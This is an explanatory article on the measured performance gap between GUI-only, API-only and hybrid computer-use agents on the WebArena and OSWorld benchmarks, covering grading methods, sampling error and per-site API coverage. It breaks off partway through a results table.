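# API-calling, hybrid and GUI-only agents on WebArena and OSWorld: the measured performance gap

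## The interfaces, the two benchmarks and how a gap is measured

A computer-use agent is a program that carries out tasks on websites or desktop software, with a language model choosing each action. It can work through the graphical user interface (GUI), clicking and typing as a person would. Often it can also work through code, either by sending requests to a site's application programming interface (API), which reads or changes the site's data directly, or by running scripts on the computer. Since October 2024, researchers have compared these methods mainly on two sets of test tasks, WebArena for websites and OSWorld for desktop software. They want to know how much an agent gains, if anything, when it is allowed to use code as well as the screen.

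In 2024 and 2025, agents that could use both APIs and the GUI usually beat GUI-only agents, sometimes by a wide margin. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured 14.8% success on WebArena for an agent that only browsed, 29.2% for one that only called APIs and 38.9% for one that did both. The gain varies with coverage (the share of the work that the API or tools can reach), the model, and the harness (the program around the model that supplies its observations, prompt, permitted actions and step limit). In some 2026 tests, the gain was negative.

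### One task by three routes

Song and colleagues give the example of a small task on GitLab, a site where programmers store and review code. The task was to count the commits (saved changes) that the user SaptakS made to a project called a11yproject. Their browsing agent logged in, opened the project, found the list of commits and began to scroll, but other people's commits filled the top of the list. At step 15, its limit, the agent had still found no commits by SaptakS, and it answered zero.

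Their API agent wrote three lines of Python. The first requested the project's commits from GitLab, the second converted the response into a list, and the third counted the entries with the right author. This count can also be wrong if the agent misses part of the list, because many APIs return long lists one page at a time. The agent's instructions told it to fetch every page. A third route is a script. If the computer has a copy of the project, one command in git, the program that records the commits, counts them by author without using the website.

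The API agent's request followed a style called REST, in which each kind of data has its own web address and the web's standard verbs act on it: GET reads a record, POST creates one, and PUT changes one. One such request, such as "list the commits in this project", is called an endpoint. The reply is structured text that a program can filter. In GraphQL, another style, the program sends a query to a single address and specifies exactly which fields to return, so one query can replace several REST requests. Song and colleagues used REST, so their results are evidence about REST rather than GraphQL.

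These routes give four types of agent. A GUI-only agent only clicks, types and scrolls. An API-only agent calls a site's API, usually from Python, and has no browser. A code-only agent only runs Python or shell commands on the computer. A hybrid agent can mix GUI actions with API calls, scripts or tools within one task.

A GUI-only agent can read a screen as text instead of pixels. Many use the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on a screen, which exists for screen readers and other assistive software. In WebArena, each entry gives an element's number, role, text and properties, so an agent can click "Add to Cart" by giving the button's number instead of guessing its coordinates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hybrid Computer Use* that the tree may omit content an application draws itself.

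In this literature, a tool is a ready-made function that the agent calls by name, such as "copy this spreadsheet column". Developers often offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing functions to a model and passing back the results. MCP doesn't restrict what a tool does. Wang and colleagues send ordinary mouse clicks through it, as does *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a system for long desktop tasks. An agent that uses MCP is therefore not necessarily a hybrid.

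### WebArena

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena* from working copies of several kinds of website, filled with data from real ones and packaged so that any lab can host them and reset them between tests. The benchmark has 812 tasks. Song and colleagues count 187 that use an online shop, 182 the shop's administration pages, 180 GitLab, 109 a map and 106 a Reddit clone, while 48 span two sites. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks. The best agent in the original paper, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41%.

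WebArena measures success in three ways. For a question, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Some answers must match exactly, others need only contain certain words, and for loosely worded ones a language model checks whether the meaning is the same. For a task that changes something, a program inspects the site afterwards, for example to check that a new post is in the right forum with the right text. For a navigation task, it checks the page the browser has reached.

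That last check is a problem for agents that skip the browser. One WebArena task is "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" (a merge request is a proposal to add code to a project). An agent passes only if the browser is at one exact address, GitLab's list of merge requests for that user. An API-only agent can fetch and return the same list with a single request, but it fails because it never opened the page.

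A hybrid agent can pass the page check. In the 2024 comparison, it was instructed to finish by browsing to a page that would confirm whatever it had learned through the API. That is sensible, but it also tends to leave the browser on a page that can pass the check. So a hybrid's lead over an API-only agent on WebArena probably comes partly from the grading and partly from real ability.

WebArena Verified is a later release that tries to correct the grading. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes it as having audited tasks and reference answers, deterministic evaluators and version-controlled data. Its scores are more reproducible, but they still depend partly on how an agent does a task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of its checks look for one particular request from the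 benchmark's own browser. To confirm a new forum post, for instance, the evaluator may look for the form submission and the server's reply. An agent that creates the post another way gets no credit, even though it has done the task.

Chow and colleagues used their own grading method instead. They did each navigation task by hand, noted something that appears only on the target page, and asked every agent to report it. They also removed 42 of the 623 single-site tasks as ambiguous or impossible, which left 581.

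The automatic checks can also misjudge browsing agents. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) covers a 165-task version of the benchmark. Human reviewers rechecked runs that the evaluator had marked as failures and found a consistent gap between the measured score and the performance they observed.

### OSWorld, OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a whole desktop. Its 369 tasks run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, under the Ubuntu operating system. The software includes the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office programs, an image editor, a mail program, a media player and a code editor. Many tasks begin with a file already open. The agent receives a screenshot, the accessibility tree or both, and replies with mouse and keyboard actions written as calls to a Python library. An agent that uses Python only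 to control the mouse and keyboard is still GUI-only.

When the agent stops, a script written for that task checks the result, such as the contents of a saved spreadsheet or the cookies left in the browser. The benchmark has 134 evaluation functions. A few tasks are impossible by design, and the correct response is to declare failure. Humans completed about 72% of the tasks, compared with 12.24% for the best model in April 2024.

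Because the evaluation script checks only the final state, nearly any way of reaching that state counts. One task asks the agent to fill each blank cell in a range with the value above it. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, notes that a short Python script can edit the file directly and still pass. OSWorld is therefore much more permissive than WebArena toward agents that avoid the interface, although some of its evaluation scripts check what is open on the screen.

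The same freedom lets an agent with only a mouse and keyboard open a terminal and type commands into it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, with no code tool in its harness, install and use Python packages for handling spreadsheets. The label "GUI-only" therefore describes the actions a harness permits, and is a poor guide to how much of the work an agent did through menus and buttons.

OSWorld's tasks have changed over time, so a score from 2024 and a score from 2026 are results on somewhat different tests. On 28 July 2025 the benchmark's makers released OSWorld-Verified, which corrected tasks that users had reported as faulty. Epoch AI found that this release altered most task instructions and that about 10% changed again afterwards, and it still found serious errors in roughly a tenth of the tasks. The number of tasks scored can also differ, because eight depend on Google Drive and often fail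 to start. The notice on XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page lets a lab either set these up by hand and report on 369 tasks or drop them and report on 361.

By 2026 the strongest agents had passed 80% on the original tasks, most of which take a person a couple of minutes. The same lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces them with 108 long workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using a tutorial, a mailbox, a bank site and an old web portal while new messages arrive. All-or-nothing marking is not very informative for tasks this long, so *OSWorld 2.0* uses checkpoints, an average of 27.25 per task, to score each task between 0 and 1.

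Two totals come out of this, which *RSIAgent* (2026) writes as formulas. With N tasks and a score sᵢ on task i:

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

If an agent meets 24 of a task's 25 equally weighted checkpoints, the task adds 0.96 to the sum for Partial and nothing to the count for Binary, so the two scores can differ widely. The best configuration at the June 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.8 with several actions per step, scored 54.8% Partial and 20.6% Binary. By October, Wang and colleagues had reached 35.19% Binary with a hybrid interface and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

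The GUI-only label can mislead on this benchmark too. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* received screenshots and screen actions, yet terminal commands made up 24.7% of what they did and clicks 27.4%.

### Matched comparisons

Measuring the effect of an extra interface requires a matched comparison, in which two agents share a model, a harness and a set of tasks, and differ only in their permitted actions. Leaderboard entries rarely meet that standard. Epoch AI noticed that systems with code tools scored considerably higher than GUI-only systems on the official OSWorld leaderboard. This suggests that code tools help, but the systems also differed in model and design, so the difference in scores does not measure the effect of the tools alone.

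*LongHorizon-Harness* differs from the official OSWorld 2.0 runs in several ways. Its agent can use shell commands as well as clicks, while the main official baselines typically rely on GUI actions. It also uses Qwen 3.7-Plus to judge the open-ended checkpoints and to simulate the user who answers the agent's questions, whereas the official runs use Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. *RSIAgent* uses a different set of tasks, an 82-task subset that runs offline, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those for all 108 tasks.

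In a properly matched test, Wang and colleagues gave their interface and a rival one the same harness and code tools for each model. With GPT-6 Astra, their interface scored 3.55 points higher on Partial. Both interfaces are hybrids, however, so the test compares hybrid designs and doesn't show how much an agent gains from being a hybrid.

Chow and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They gave three models the same step-by-step agent and 30-step limit, first with the browser alone and then with the browser and APIs. Success over the 581 tasks rose from 55.1% to 66.7%. The two setups were closely but not perfectly matched, because the hybrid version also received API documentation and advice about each site, and the advice may have helped by itself.

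Even in an exactly matched comparison, the step limit can favor one interface. A script may do in one step what takes forty clicks. The browsing agent in the GitLab example failed because it ran out of steps, and with a higher limit it might have scrolled far enough. Whether this is seen as unfair to clicking or as the very advantage of code, readers need to know the limit, which was 15 steps in the first OSWorld experiments and 500 in OSWorld 2.0.

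How a harness packs actions into steps may also affect scores. OSWorld 2.0 reports that Claude Opus 4.7's Binary score rose from 13.9% to 18.2% when the model could send several actions per step instead of one, while its Partial score hardly changed (49.1% and 48.9%). The batching tool enabled for these runs only bundles calls that the model could otherwise make one at a time.

### Sampling error

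Some gaps are due to chance. We can treat a benchmark's tasks as a sample of all the tasks its makers might have written. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share, its typical distance from the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% success on OSWorld's 361 tasks, the standard error is 0.5/19, or about 2.6 percentage points.

The difference between two separate runs is noisier than either score because both scores carry error. Multiplying the standard error of one score by √2 gives about 3.7 points for the difference. As a rule of thumb, chance is an unlikely explanation once a gap reaches about twice its standard error, which is a little over 7 points here. A 3-point gap on 361 tasks is about 11 tasks, and with only one run of each agent it is weak evidence of a real difference.

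| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error at 50% success | Gap between two separate runs that chance would rarely produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 1.8 points | 4.9 points |
| OSWorld, without Google Drive tasks | 361 | 2.6 points | 7.3 points |
| OSWorld 2.0 (Binary) | 108 | 4.8 points | 13.3 points |

By this measure, the hybrid agent's 24-point lead over the browsing agent in 2024 is far larger than sampling error, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. The rise of about 4 points in Binary score from sending several actions per step was measured on only 108 tasks and could easily be due to chance.

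When both agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails count in the comparison. Suppose that on 361 tasks the hybrid alone solves 30 and the GUI-only agent alone solves 19. The gap is again 11 tasks, or 3 points, but its standard error falls to about 1.9 points. Even with this more sensitive test, the gap is less than twice the standard error. Few papers report how many tasks only one agent solved, so readers often cannot calculate this error themselves.

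WebArena's standard error also needs adjusting because its 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, such as forking (copying) a given project. Tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the benchmark would have about 241 independent tests, and the standard error at a 50% success rate would be 3.2 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between that and the 1.8 points for 812 independent tasks.

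Scores for single sites need the most caution. In Chow and colleagues' study, adding APIs lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 53.2% to 50.3% on the shop and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 47.2% to 42.5% on the forum. Each drop is five tasks, well within what chance could produce. Gemini's gain on the shop's administration pages, from 48.7% to 86.0%, is 56 tasks out of 150.

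## October 2024: browsing, API and hybrid agents compared on WebArena

Yueqi Song, Frank Xu, Shuyan Zhou and Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon University posted the first direct comparison of browsing and API agents on the same websites on 21 October 2024. A revised version appeared in *Findings of the ACL*, a computational linguistics publication, in July 2025. They asked what would change if agents could also use APIs for tasks that researchers had normally treated as browsing tasks. Three of the four had helped to build WebArena, and three had helped to build OpenHands, the open-source platform on which the team ran its agents.

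### How the agents worked

All three agents used GPT-4o and had a fixed number of steps per task. The browsing agent came with OpenHands. At each step it read the page's accessibility tree and a record of its earlier actions, then chose from about 14 browser actions, such as clicking an element, filling in a field, scrolling or opening an address.

The API-only agent was adapted from CodeAct, an OpenHands agent that works by writing and running code. Song and colleagues gave it an access token for the site, a list of endpoints and some advice, such as to look at a reply before writing code to process it. If a site had fewer than 100 endpoints, the prompt contained the full documentation. For larger APIs, it contained only each endpoint's name and a short description. To use one of these endpoints, the agent first called a function that returned its parameters and a sample reply.

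OpenHands had no agent that could both browse and call APIs natively, so Song and colleagues built the hybrid by adding a browser to the API-only agent. In each step the hybrid could run Python or browser commands, but not both. Its prompt instructed it to try APIs first and browse only when no useful API existed, although they describe it as free to choose between the two. The prompt also required the final page visit described earlier.

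### Overall results

| Agent | Tasks passed, of 812 | Success | Average steps | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 120 | 14.8% | 8.4 | $0.1 |
| API-only | 237 | 29.2% | 7.8 | $1.2 |
| Hybrid | 316 | 38.9% | 8.5 | $1.4 |

The API-only agent passed about twice as many tasks as the browsing agent, even though it could not open web pages. The hybrid agent passed 79 more tasks than the API-only agent, nearly all of them on the shop's administration pages and the Reddit clone.

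In the first version of the paper, Song and colleagues reported 35.8% for the hybrid, and some later summaries still use that figure. The higher score in the later version comes entirely from the Reddit clone, where the hybrid went from completing 30 of 106 tasks to 55. A larger API doesn't explain the rise, because both versions list 31 endpoints for this site and the API-only agent scored 18.9% there in both. The change increased the hybrid's overall lead over the API-only agent from 6.6 points to 9.7.

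### Two tasks on GitLab

The commit-counting task shows why an API can help. Browsing failed after 15 steps, while the API approach needed three lines of Python. A browsing agent has to read each batch of commits and keep a running count across steps. With the API, code counts the commits, so the model doesn't have to read the list.

But the three lines leave out some of the work. In the published code, the request URL is shorter than the one in the agent's instructions, and the access token is missing. The agent was also instructed to look up an endpoint's documentation before using it, which takes a step. Over all the GitLab tasks, the API-only agent averaged 7.0 steps and the browsing agent 9.4, a far smaller saving than this example suggests.

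In another GitLab task, having both browsing and API access did not help. The agents had to find the email address of the contributor with the most commits to a project called "ai". The API-only agent made one call to the GitLab endpoint that lists a project's contributors and returned the email address in the first entry. The answer was right, but this method works only if the list begins with the most active contributor.

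The hybrid agent had access to the same endpoint but never used it. It opened the project, went to the list of commits and tried to count them for each contributor, just as the browsing agent did. Both ran out of steps before they had seen all the commits. Browsing was a poor choice, and it also went against the hybrid agent's prompt, which instructed it to try APIs first.

### What the hybrid did

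Song and colleagues sorted the hybrid's tasks by the kinds of action it took. The main text and the appendix of the final paper give slightly different figures:

| Actions in the task | Share of tasks, main text | Success, main text | Share of tasks, appendix | Success, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing only | 14.3% | 25.0% | 12.1% | 23.5% (23 of 98) |
| API only | 8.0% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 39.1% (25 of 64) |
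| Both | 77.7% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 41.2% (268 of 650) |

The appendix counts are probably more reliable. They add up to 316 passes in 812 tasks, which matches the hybrid's reported 38.9%. The shares in the main text match those in the first version, so they seem to predate the new Reddit results.

The hybrid agent chose its own route for each task, so the rows contain different kinds of task, and neither set of figures establishes that mixing the two routes makes an agent more successful. Of the 98 tasks on which the hybrid only browsed, 72 were on the online shop. It did poorly there by every route, with 23.6% success when it only browsed, 21.4% when it only called APIs and 27.7% when it did both.

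We can adjust for this with the appendix counts. We average the hybrid agent's per-site success rates on tasks where it used both browsing and APIs, weighting each site by its number of browsing-only tasks. The result is 31.4%, compared with 23.5% for the browsing-only tasks, which shrinks the gap from about 18 points to about 8. Chance could explain the remaining gap, because the success rate on just 98 browsing-only tasks has a standard error of 4.3 points, and the 31.4% figure has sampling error too.

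Even a clear gap within a single site would not prove that mixing helps, because the hybrid agent may have browsed when it saw no suitable endpoint, and those tasks may be harder with any method. There is also no sign that using both methods beat using the API alone, since 39.1% and 41.2% are well within sampling error of each other.

The "both" category is also very broad. The prompt required the agent to visit a page after any use of APIs, so a task counts as "both" even if the agent did all the work through the API and then opened one page to check. A task also counts if every API call failed and the agent did everything in the browser. The hybrid did divide the work usefully in some tasks. In one on the shop's administration pages, it found a product through the API and deleted the product's negative reviews in the browser. The 77.7% figure doesn't show how common such cases were, and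 it may mostly reflect how often the hybrid followed its instructions.

### Steps and cost

The three agents took similar numbers of steps. The API-only agent averaged 0.6 fewer steps than the browsing agent, but took more on the shop and its administration pages. Tasks that the API could solve needed an average of 2.1 API calls. The agent spent most of its other steps reading documentation, fixing its own errors and checking results. The hybrid agent took the most steps, probably because it was instructed to check its API results in the browser.

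These averages also show that the 15-step limit set by Song and colleagues does not explain all of the browsing agent's failures. If every task takes at least one step, an average of 8.4 means that at most 53% of tasks can have reached the limit. The agent failed 85% of tasks, so at least 32% of all tasks ended in failure before the limit, and a higher limit would not have changed those results.

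The agents differed much more in cost than in number of steps. The hybrid agent cost $1.4 per task, 14 times the browsing agent's $0.1, although rounding exaggerates the ratio. *OpenHands* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, reports a cost of $0.15 per task for its browsing agent on GPT-4o, which would make the hybrid about nine times as expensive.

Song and colleagues attribute the difference in cost mainly to the length of the prompts. The browsing agent needed only a description of its few actions, while the API-only and hybrid agents received a list of all the site's API endpoints, 988 of them on GitLab. Model providers charge for input as well as output, and an agent normally resends its prompt at every step, so a long list makes each step more expensive. The hybrid agent cost an average of $2.0 per task on GitLab and $0.6 on the Reddit clone, which had the shortest API documentation.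 Song and colleagues suggest that retrieving only the endpoints relevant to each task could lower the cost.

They consider the higher success rate worth the extra cost. Adding a browser to the API-only agent lowered the cost per passed task from about $4.10 to about $3.60. The browsing agent cost about $1 per passed task, or $0.15 per task attempted. Whether the hybrid is worth its higher cost than the browsing agent depends on the value of the additional tasks it passed, which cost a little over $5 each.

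The comparison also doesn't control for spending. Nine times the budget would have paid for several attempts at each task by the browsing agent, or for a more elaborate browsing agent, but the study tests neither.

### The strength of the browsing agent

A score of 14.8% was low for a browsing agent in October 2024. Song and colleagues' results table includes two that did much better. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which saves routines from earlier tasks and reuses them, scored 35.5%, and SteP scored 36.5%. Song and colleagues note that WebArena's tasks inspired SteP's prompts, so they claim the best result only among task-agnostic agents, those whose design does not draw on the benchmark's tasks.

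The hybrid's lead over AWM was narrow, at 3.4 points in the final version and 0.3 points in the first. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. AWM also ran on GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o.

The 14.8% is the same score *OpenHands* reports for its stock browsing agent with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so Song and colleagues may have reused that result. The OpenHands team called this agent a simple baseline and gave it no worked examples. They also tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got 15.5%, which suggests changing the model made little difference.

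Changing the harness seems to have mattered more. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a common set of software for testing web agents and reports results on all 812 WebArena tasks for a browsing agent that received no screenshots. The agent scored 31.4% with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 36.2% with a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A very similar agent had scored 23.5% with an older version of GPT-4o. Better training may explain GPT-4o's improvement, but the BrowserGym team also raise the possibility that parts of the public benchmark had entered its training data.

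With the BrowserGym agent's 31.4% as the baseline, the hybrid agent's lead falls from 24.1 points to 7.5, which is still about three standard errors. The API-only agent falls 2.2 points behind. This comparison uses different harnesses and perhaps different versions of the model, so the smaller gaps are no better than the original ones as estimates of what APIs add. They do show that the size of the gain depends heavily on which browsing agent is the baseline.

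Later work raised browsing scores much higher with the same model family. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a browsing agent that reached 54.6% on WebArena with GPT-4o. The agent considers several possible actions at a time, scores them, and goes back to try another if the one it chose doesn't work. It scored 42.7% with a search budget of 10 steps, above the hybrid's 38.9%, and 48.4% with 15. However, it used a newer version of GPT-4o than the hybrid did, and it uses the model more at each step, so equal step counts don't mean equal computation.

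| Agent | Model | Actions | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, browsing | GPT-4o | Browser | 14.8% |
| *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, earlier run | GPT-4o, older version | Browser | 23.5% |
| Song and colleagues, API-only | GPT-4o | APIs through Python | 29.2% |
| *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Browser | 31.4% |
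| AWM | GPT-4 | Browser | 35.5% |
| Song and colleagues, hybrid | GPT-4o | Browser and APIs | 38.9% |
| *WebOperator*, 20-step search | GPT-4o, later version | Browser | 54.6% |

The 2024 study tested only one browsing agent, so it can't show whether a stronger agent would gain as much from APIs as a weak one. A stronger agent might gain less if it already solves many of the tasks that APIs would make easy.

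### What the 24-point gain measures

The 24.1-point gap is between a simple browsing agent and a hybrid agent built on CodeAct. Besides calling APIs, the hybrid could run Python to count, sort or calculate. It had pages of API documentation, which may have taught the model something about how each site organizes its data. Its prompt also included advice on ambiguous requests, such as considering whether a name might belong to a product, a user or a category. The study doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of API access.

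*OpenHands* reports that its CodeAct agent, which could run code but had no list of endpoints, scored 14.5% on WebArena with GPT-4o, almost the same as the browsing agent. This is weak evidence about Python's contribution, because CodeAct handed its web tasks over to the browsing agent.

The hybrid and API-only agents are much more alike. Both used CodeAct, Python and the API documentation, but only the hybrid had a browser and the instructions that came with it. The hybrid's 9.7-point lead, about four standard errors, is therefore the study's closest result to a matched comparison. It measures the value of adding a browser to an agent that already has APIs. The study has no equally close pair for measuring the value of adding APIs to a browsing agent, which is how its results are usually read.

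The required page visit complicates even this result, because it can help the hybrid agent pass WebArena's page checks as well as catch real mistakes. The help with page checks may have been modest on GitLab, where the hybrid passed only one more task than the API-only agent (80 compared with 79), even though some tasks there, such as the one about merge requests, have page checks. Without a list of the tasks each agent passed, readers can't tell whether the page visits earned few extra passes on GitLab or earned more that were offset by losses like the contributor task.

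In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues argue that research on web agents often draws conclusions about tools from small experiments, and sometimes from settings that are not comparable. The 2024 study, with 812 tasks, was not especially small, but its headline comparison does have the problem of settings that are not comparable. A cleaner test would have removed only the APIs from the hybrid agent and kept its harness and general instructions. Chow and colleagues came closer to this in 2026, and their gain from adding APIs was about half as large as in the 2024 study.

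## How the gain depends on each site's API and its documentation

The hybrid agent's 24-point lead over browsing is an average across sites with very different APIs. GitLab has 988 endpoints and full official documentation, while the Reddit clone came with no API documentation. Song and colleagues rated each site's API and documentation as good, fair or poor, and concluded that their quality significantly affects how well an API agent performs.

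| Site | Tasks | Endpoints | Rating | Browsing | API-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 988 | Good | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 109 | 53 | Good | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 187 | 556 | Fair | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 556 (same API) | Fair | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Reddit clone | 106 | 31 | Poor | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks on two sites | 48 | Both sites' APIs | None | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

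The API-only agent's scores roughly follow the ratings. It passed about 45% of tasks on the two sites rated good, and between 19% and 25% on the other three. The scores follow the number of endpoints less closely, since the agent did as well on the map, with 53 endpoints, as on GitLab, with 988.

### Which sites supplied the gain

Converting the percentages into task counts shows how much each site contributed to the overall result. The API-only score on the map site converts to between 49 and 50 tasks, and rounding up to 50 gives the published total.

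| Site | API-only compared with browsing | Hybrid compared with API-only |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | +56 tasks | +1 |
| Map | +28 | 0 |
| Shop | +28 | +1 |
| Shop administration | −3 | +38 |
| Reddit clone | +9 | +35 |
| Tasks on two sites | −1 | +4 |
| Total | +117 | +79 |

GitLab and the map accounted for 84 of the API-only agent's net gain of 117 tasks (72%), although they have only 36% of the benchmark's tasks. Shop administration and the Reddit clone accounted for 73 of the hybrid agent's further gain of 79 tasks (92%).

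The API-only agent scored slightly below the browsing agent on shop administration (by three tasks) and on the two-site tasks (by one), although the first version of the paper states that it scored higher on every site. Chance could easily explain such small differences, but there is no sign that the API alone helped with shop administration, which makes up over a fifth of the benchmark's tasks.

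On the GitLab, map and shopping sites, adding a browser to the API-only agent let it complete two more of the 476 tasks. There was room for a larger gain, since both agents still failed more than half of the GitLab tasks.

### How the documentation reached the agents

Song and colleagues collected the documentation by hand, using the official reference pages for GitLab. The map needed three APIs, for finding places, planning routes and accessing the map database, and the team added only an explanation of how to send requests from Python. The shop and its administration pages share the Adobe Commerce API, whose documentation is a machine-readable specification. The administration tasks also required a special access token, which allows actions such as changing a price or deleting a product.

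Only the map and the Reddit clone had few enough endpoints for the prompt to contain their full documentation. On the other three sites, the agent worked from the short list of endpoints and looked up the details. If an endpoint was unsuitable or a request failed, it could look up another endpoint. For a task on two sites, the prompt labeled which endpoints belonged to which site.

This arrangement keeps the prompt to a manageable length, but the agent has to recognize the right endpoint from a very short description. It also means the sites differed in how the agent received the documentation as well as in its quality.

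The Reddit clone runs on Postmill, an open-source forum program, and had no API documentation. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o a file containing the code behind the endpoints and had it write documentation with inputs, expected outputs and sample calls. This method requires access to the site's code. They suggest that example requests could be used when the code isn't available.

The "poor" rating therefore describes what the site offered, but the agent's prompt included the full documentation in repaired form. The agent's low score on Reddit is evidence about the effect of having few endpoints, but little evidence about how an agent copes with bad documentation.

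### Adding endpoints to the Reddit clone

In one experiment, Song and colleagues expanded the API of the Reddit clone, which initially had 18 endpoints and lacked common forum functions such as voting on posts. After the API-only agent did badly, they added 13 endpoints, including one for voting, and tried to imitate the official Reddit API. The agent's success rate on the site rose from 9.4% to 18.9%, or from 10 tasks to 20.

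With 106 tasks, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of about 4.7 points. The 9.4-point rise is about twice that, which is just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. A list of the tasks passed in each run would allow a better test.

The rise makes sense, because an API-only agent cannot vote on a post unless the API has an endpoint for voting. But the size of the rise depends on which endpoints the researchers added. Some of WebArena's Reddit tasks require voting, and the researchers wrote the new endpoints after seeing the agent struggle. A site owner who added 13 endpoints without knowing the agents' tasks might see a smaller improvement. Even with 31 endpoints, the API had no way to search for a particular post, and the agent still failed 81% of the tasks.

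### Tasks beyond the API

Song and colleagues examined 100 tasks to find out why the API-only agent failed. The agent solved 33, and another 50 were beyond what the API could do. It misunderstood the task in 6 cases and made bad API calls in the other 11.

Gaps in API coverage accounted for about three quarters of the failures. The agent succeeded on 66% of the 50 tasks the API covered. If it had done equally well on the other 50, better coverage would have added 33 passes, while eliminating bad calls would have added at most 11. The figure of 33 is a rough estimate, because the tasks an API leaves out may also be harder.

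The analysis is hard to reconcile with the ratings. According to Song and colleagues, GitLab's API covers all but a small fraction of the site's tasks, and the map's API covers most of the essential uses. If both covered everything and half of all WebArena tasks were beyond the APIs, only about 22% of the tasks on the remaining sites would be within reach. The API-only agent passed 21% of the tasks on those sites, so it would have to pass nearly every reachable task there while failing more than half of the tasks on GitLab and the map. Sampling error in a set of 100 tasks may explain part of the discrepancy. WebArena's page checks may also explain some of it, if the researchers counted tasks that end on a particular page as beyond the API.

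A large API can still lack the endpoints a task needs. One task on the shop's administration pages was to delete all negative reviews of a product called Sybil running short. The API had endpoints for products but no relevant ones for retrieving or deleting reviews, so the API-only agent could not do the task. The browsing agent could in principle have done it, but needed too many steps to find the product, open its reviews, pick out the negative ones and delete them. The hybrid agent completed the task by combining the API and the browser.

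Missing endpoints probably affect many tasks. Another administration task is to count the store's reviews that contain the word "satisfied", which an agent can't do through the API because none of its 556 endpoints gives access to reviews. The shopping API also can't add an item to a customer's wish list, and GitLab's API has no endpoint that returns the private token for a user's activity feed.

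### Does API quality explain the gain?

The evidence that API quality affects the gain comes mostly from five sites. The API-only agent led the browsing agent by 31 points on GitLab and 25 on the map, the two sites whose APIs were rated good. Its lead was 15 points on the shop, 8 on Reddit and −2 on shop administration. If the ratings were unrelated to the gain, the two sites rated good would still have the two largest gains one time in ten.

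The shop and its administration pages are the clearest evidence against a simple link between API quality and gain. They share an API, documentation and a rating, yet the API-only agent gained 15 points on the shop and nothing on the administration pages. *Doc2Agent* (Ni, Jian and colleagues, 2025) counts 108 endpoints for the shop's customers and 555 for its administrators, so the agent gained more where it had fewer endpoints. The gain probably depends on whether the API supports the particular tasks in the benchmark, which a general rating doesn't measure.

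The ratings are an even worse predictor of the hybrid agent's results. Its highest score, 51.9%, was on the Reddit clone, the only site rated poor. Its lead over browsing was also largest there, at about 42 points. That lead was only 18 points in the first version of the paper, before the unexplained jump in the hybrid's Reddit score. In Chow and colleagues' 2026 results, the largest gain from adding APIs was on the shop's administration pages, where Gemini 3.5 Flash improved by 37 points. A hybrid can use the API for the parts of a task that the API handles well and browse for the rest, so an incomplete API can still be very useful.

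Song and colleagues also suggest that sites with good APIs tend to have clean interfaces, which would help browsing agents too. Their results offer little support for this. The browsing agent scored highest on shop administration, whose API was rated fair, and passed only 12.8% of tasks on GitLab.

"Quality" combines coverage, which determines whether a suitable request exists, and documentation, which determines whether the agent can find that request and use it correctly. GitLab is strong on both, and Reddit was originally weak on both. The Reddit experiment changed coverage, but no experiment in the study changed the documentation while keeping the endpoints fixed.

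### Better tools from the same documentation

Ni and colleagues at Brandeis University came closer to such a test. They used the WebArena APIs and an agent of the same type, also running on GPT-4o. Their agent called Python functions that language models had prepared in advance, instead of reading raw documentation and composing requests.

To make a function, a model extracts the details of an endpoint and writes code that checks the inputs and fills in default values. The system calls the function with sample inputs and compares the reply with the one a model predicts from the description. If the call fails, another agent uses the error message to rewrite the code, for up to three rounds. Documentation often omits valid example values, such as a real project's identifier, so the system collects values from the replies of functions that already work. For the shop and its administration pages,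 where the endpoints are complicated, the system writes up to ten simpler functions per documentation page, each for a specific use.

The agent ended up with fewer functions than the APIs have endpoints. GitLab's 988 endpoints gave 213 working functions, and the shop's 108 gave 35. It still scored higher than the agent that worked from the documentation on all four sites:

| Site | API-only, direct calls | API-only, Ni and colleagues' functions | Hybrid, original grading | Hybrid, changed grading |
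|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 43.9% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 47.2% |
| Map | 45.4% | 58.7% | 45.9% | 50.5% |
| Shop | 25.1% | 39.6% | 25.7% | 29.4% |
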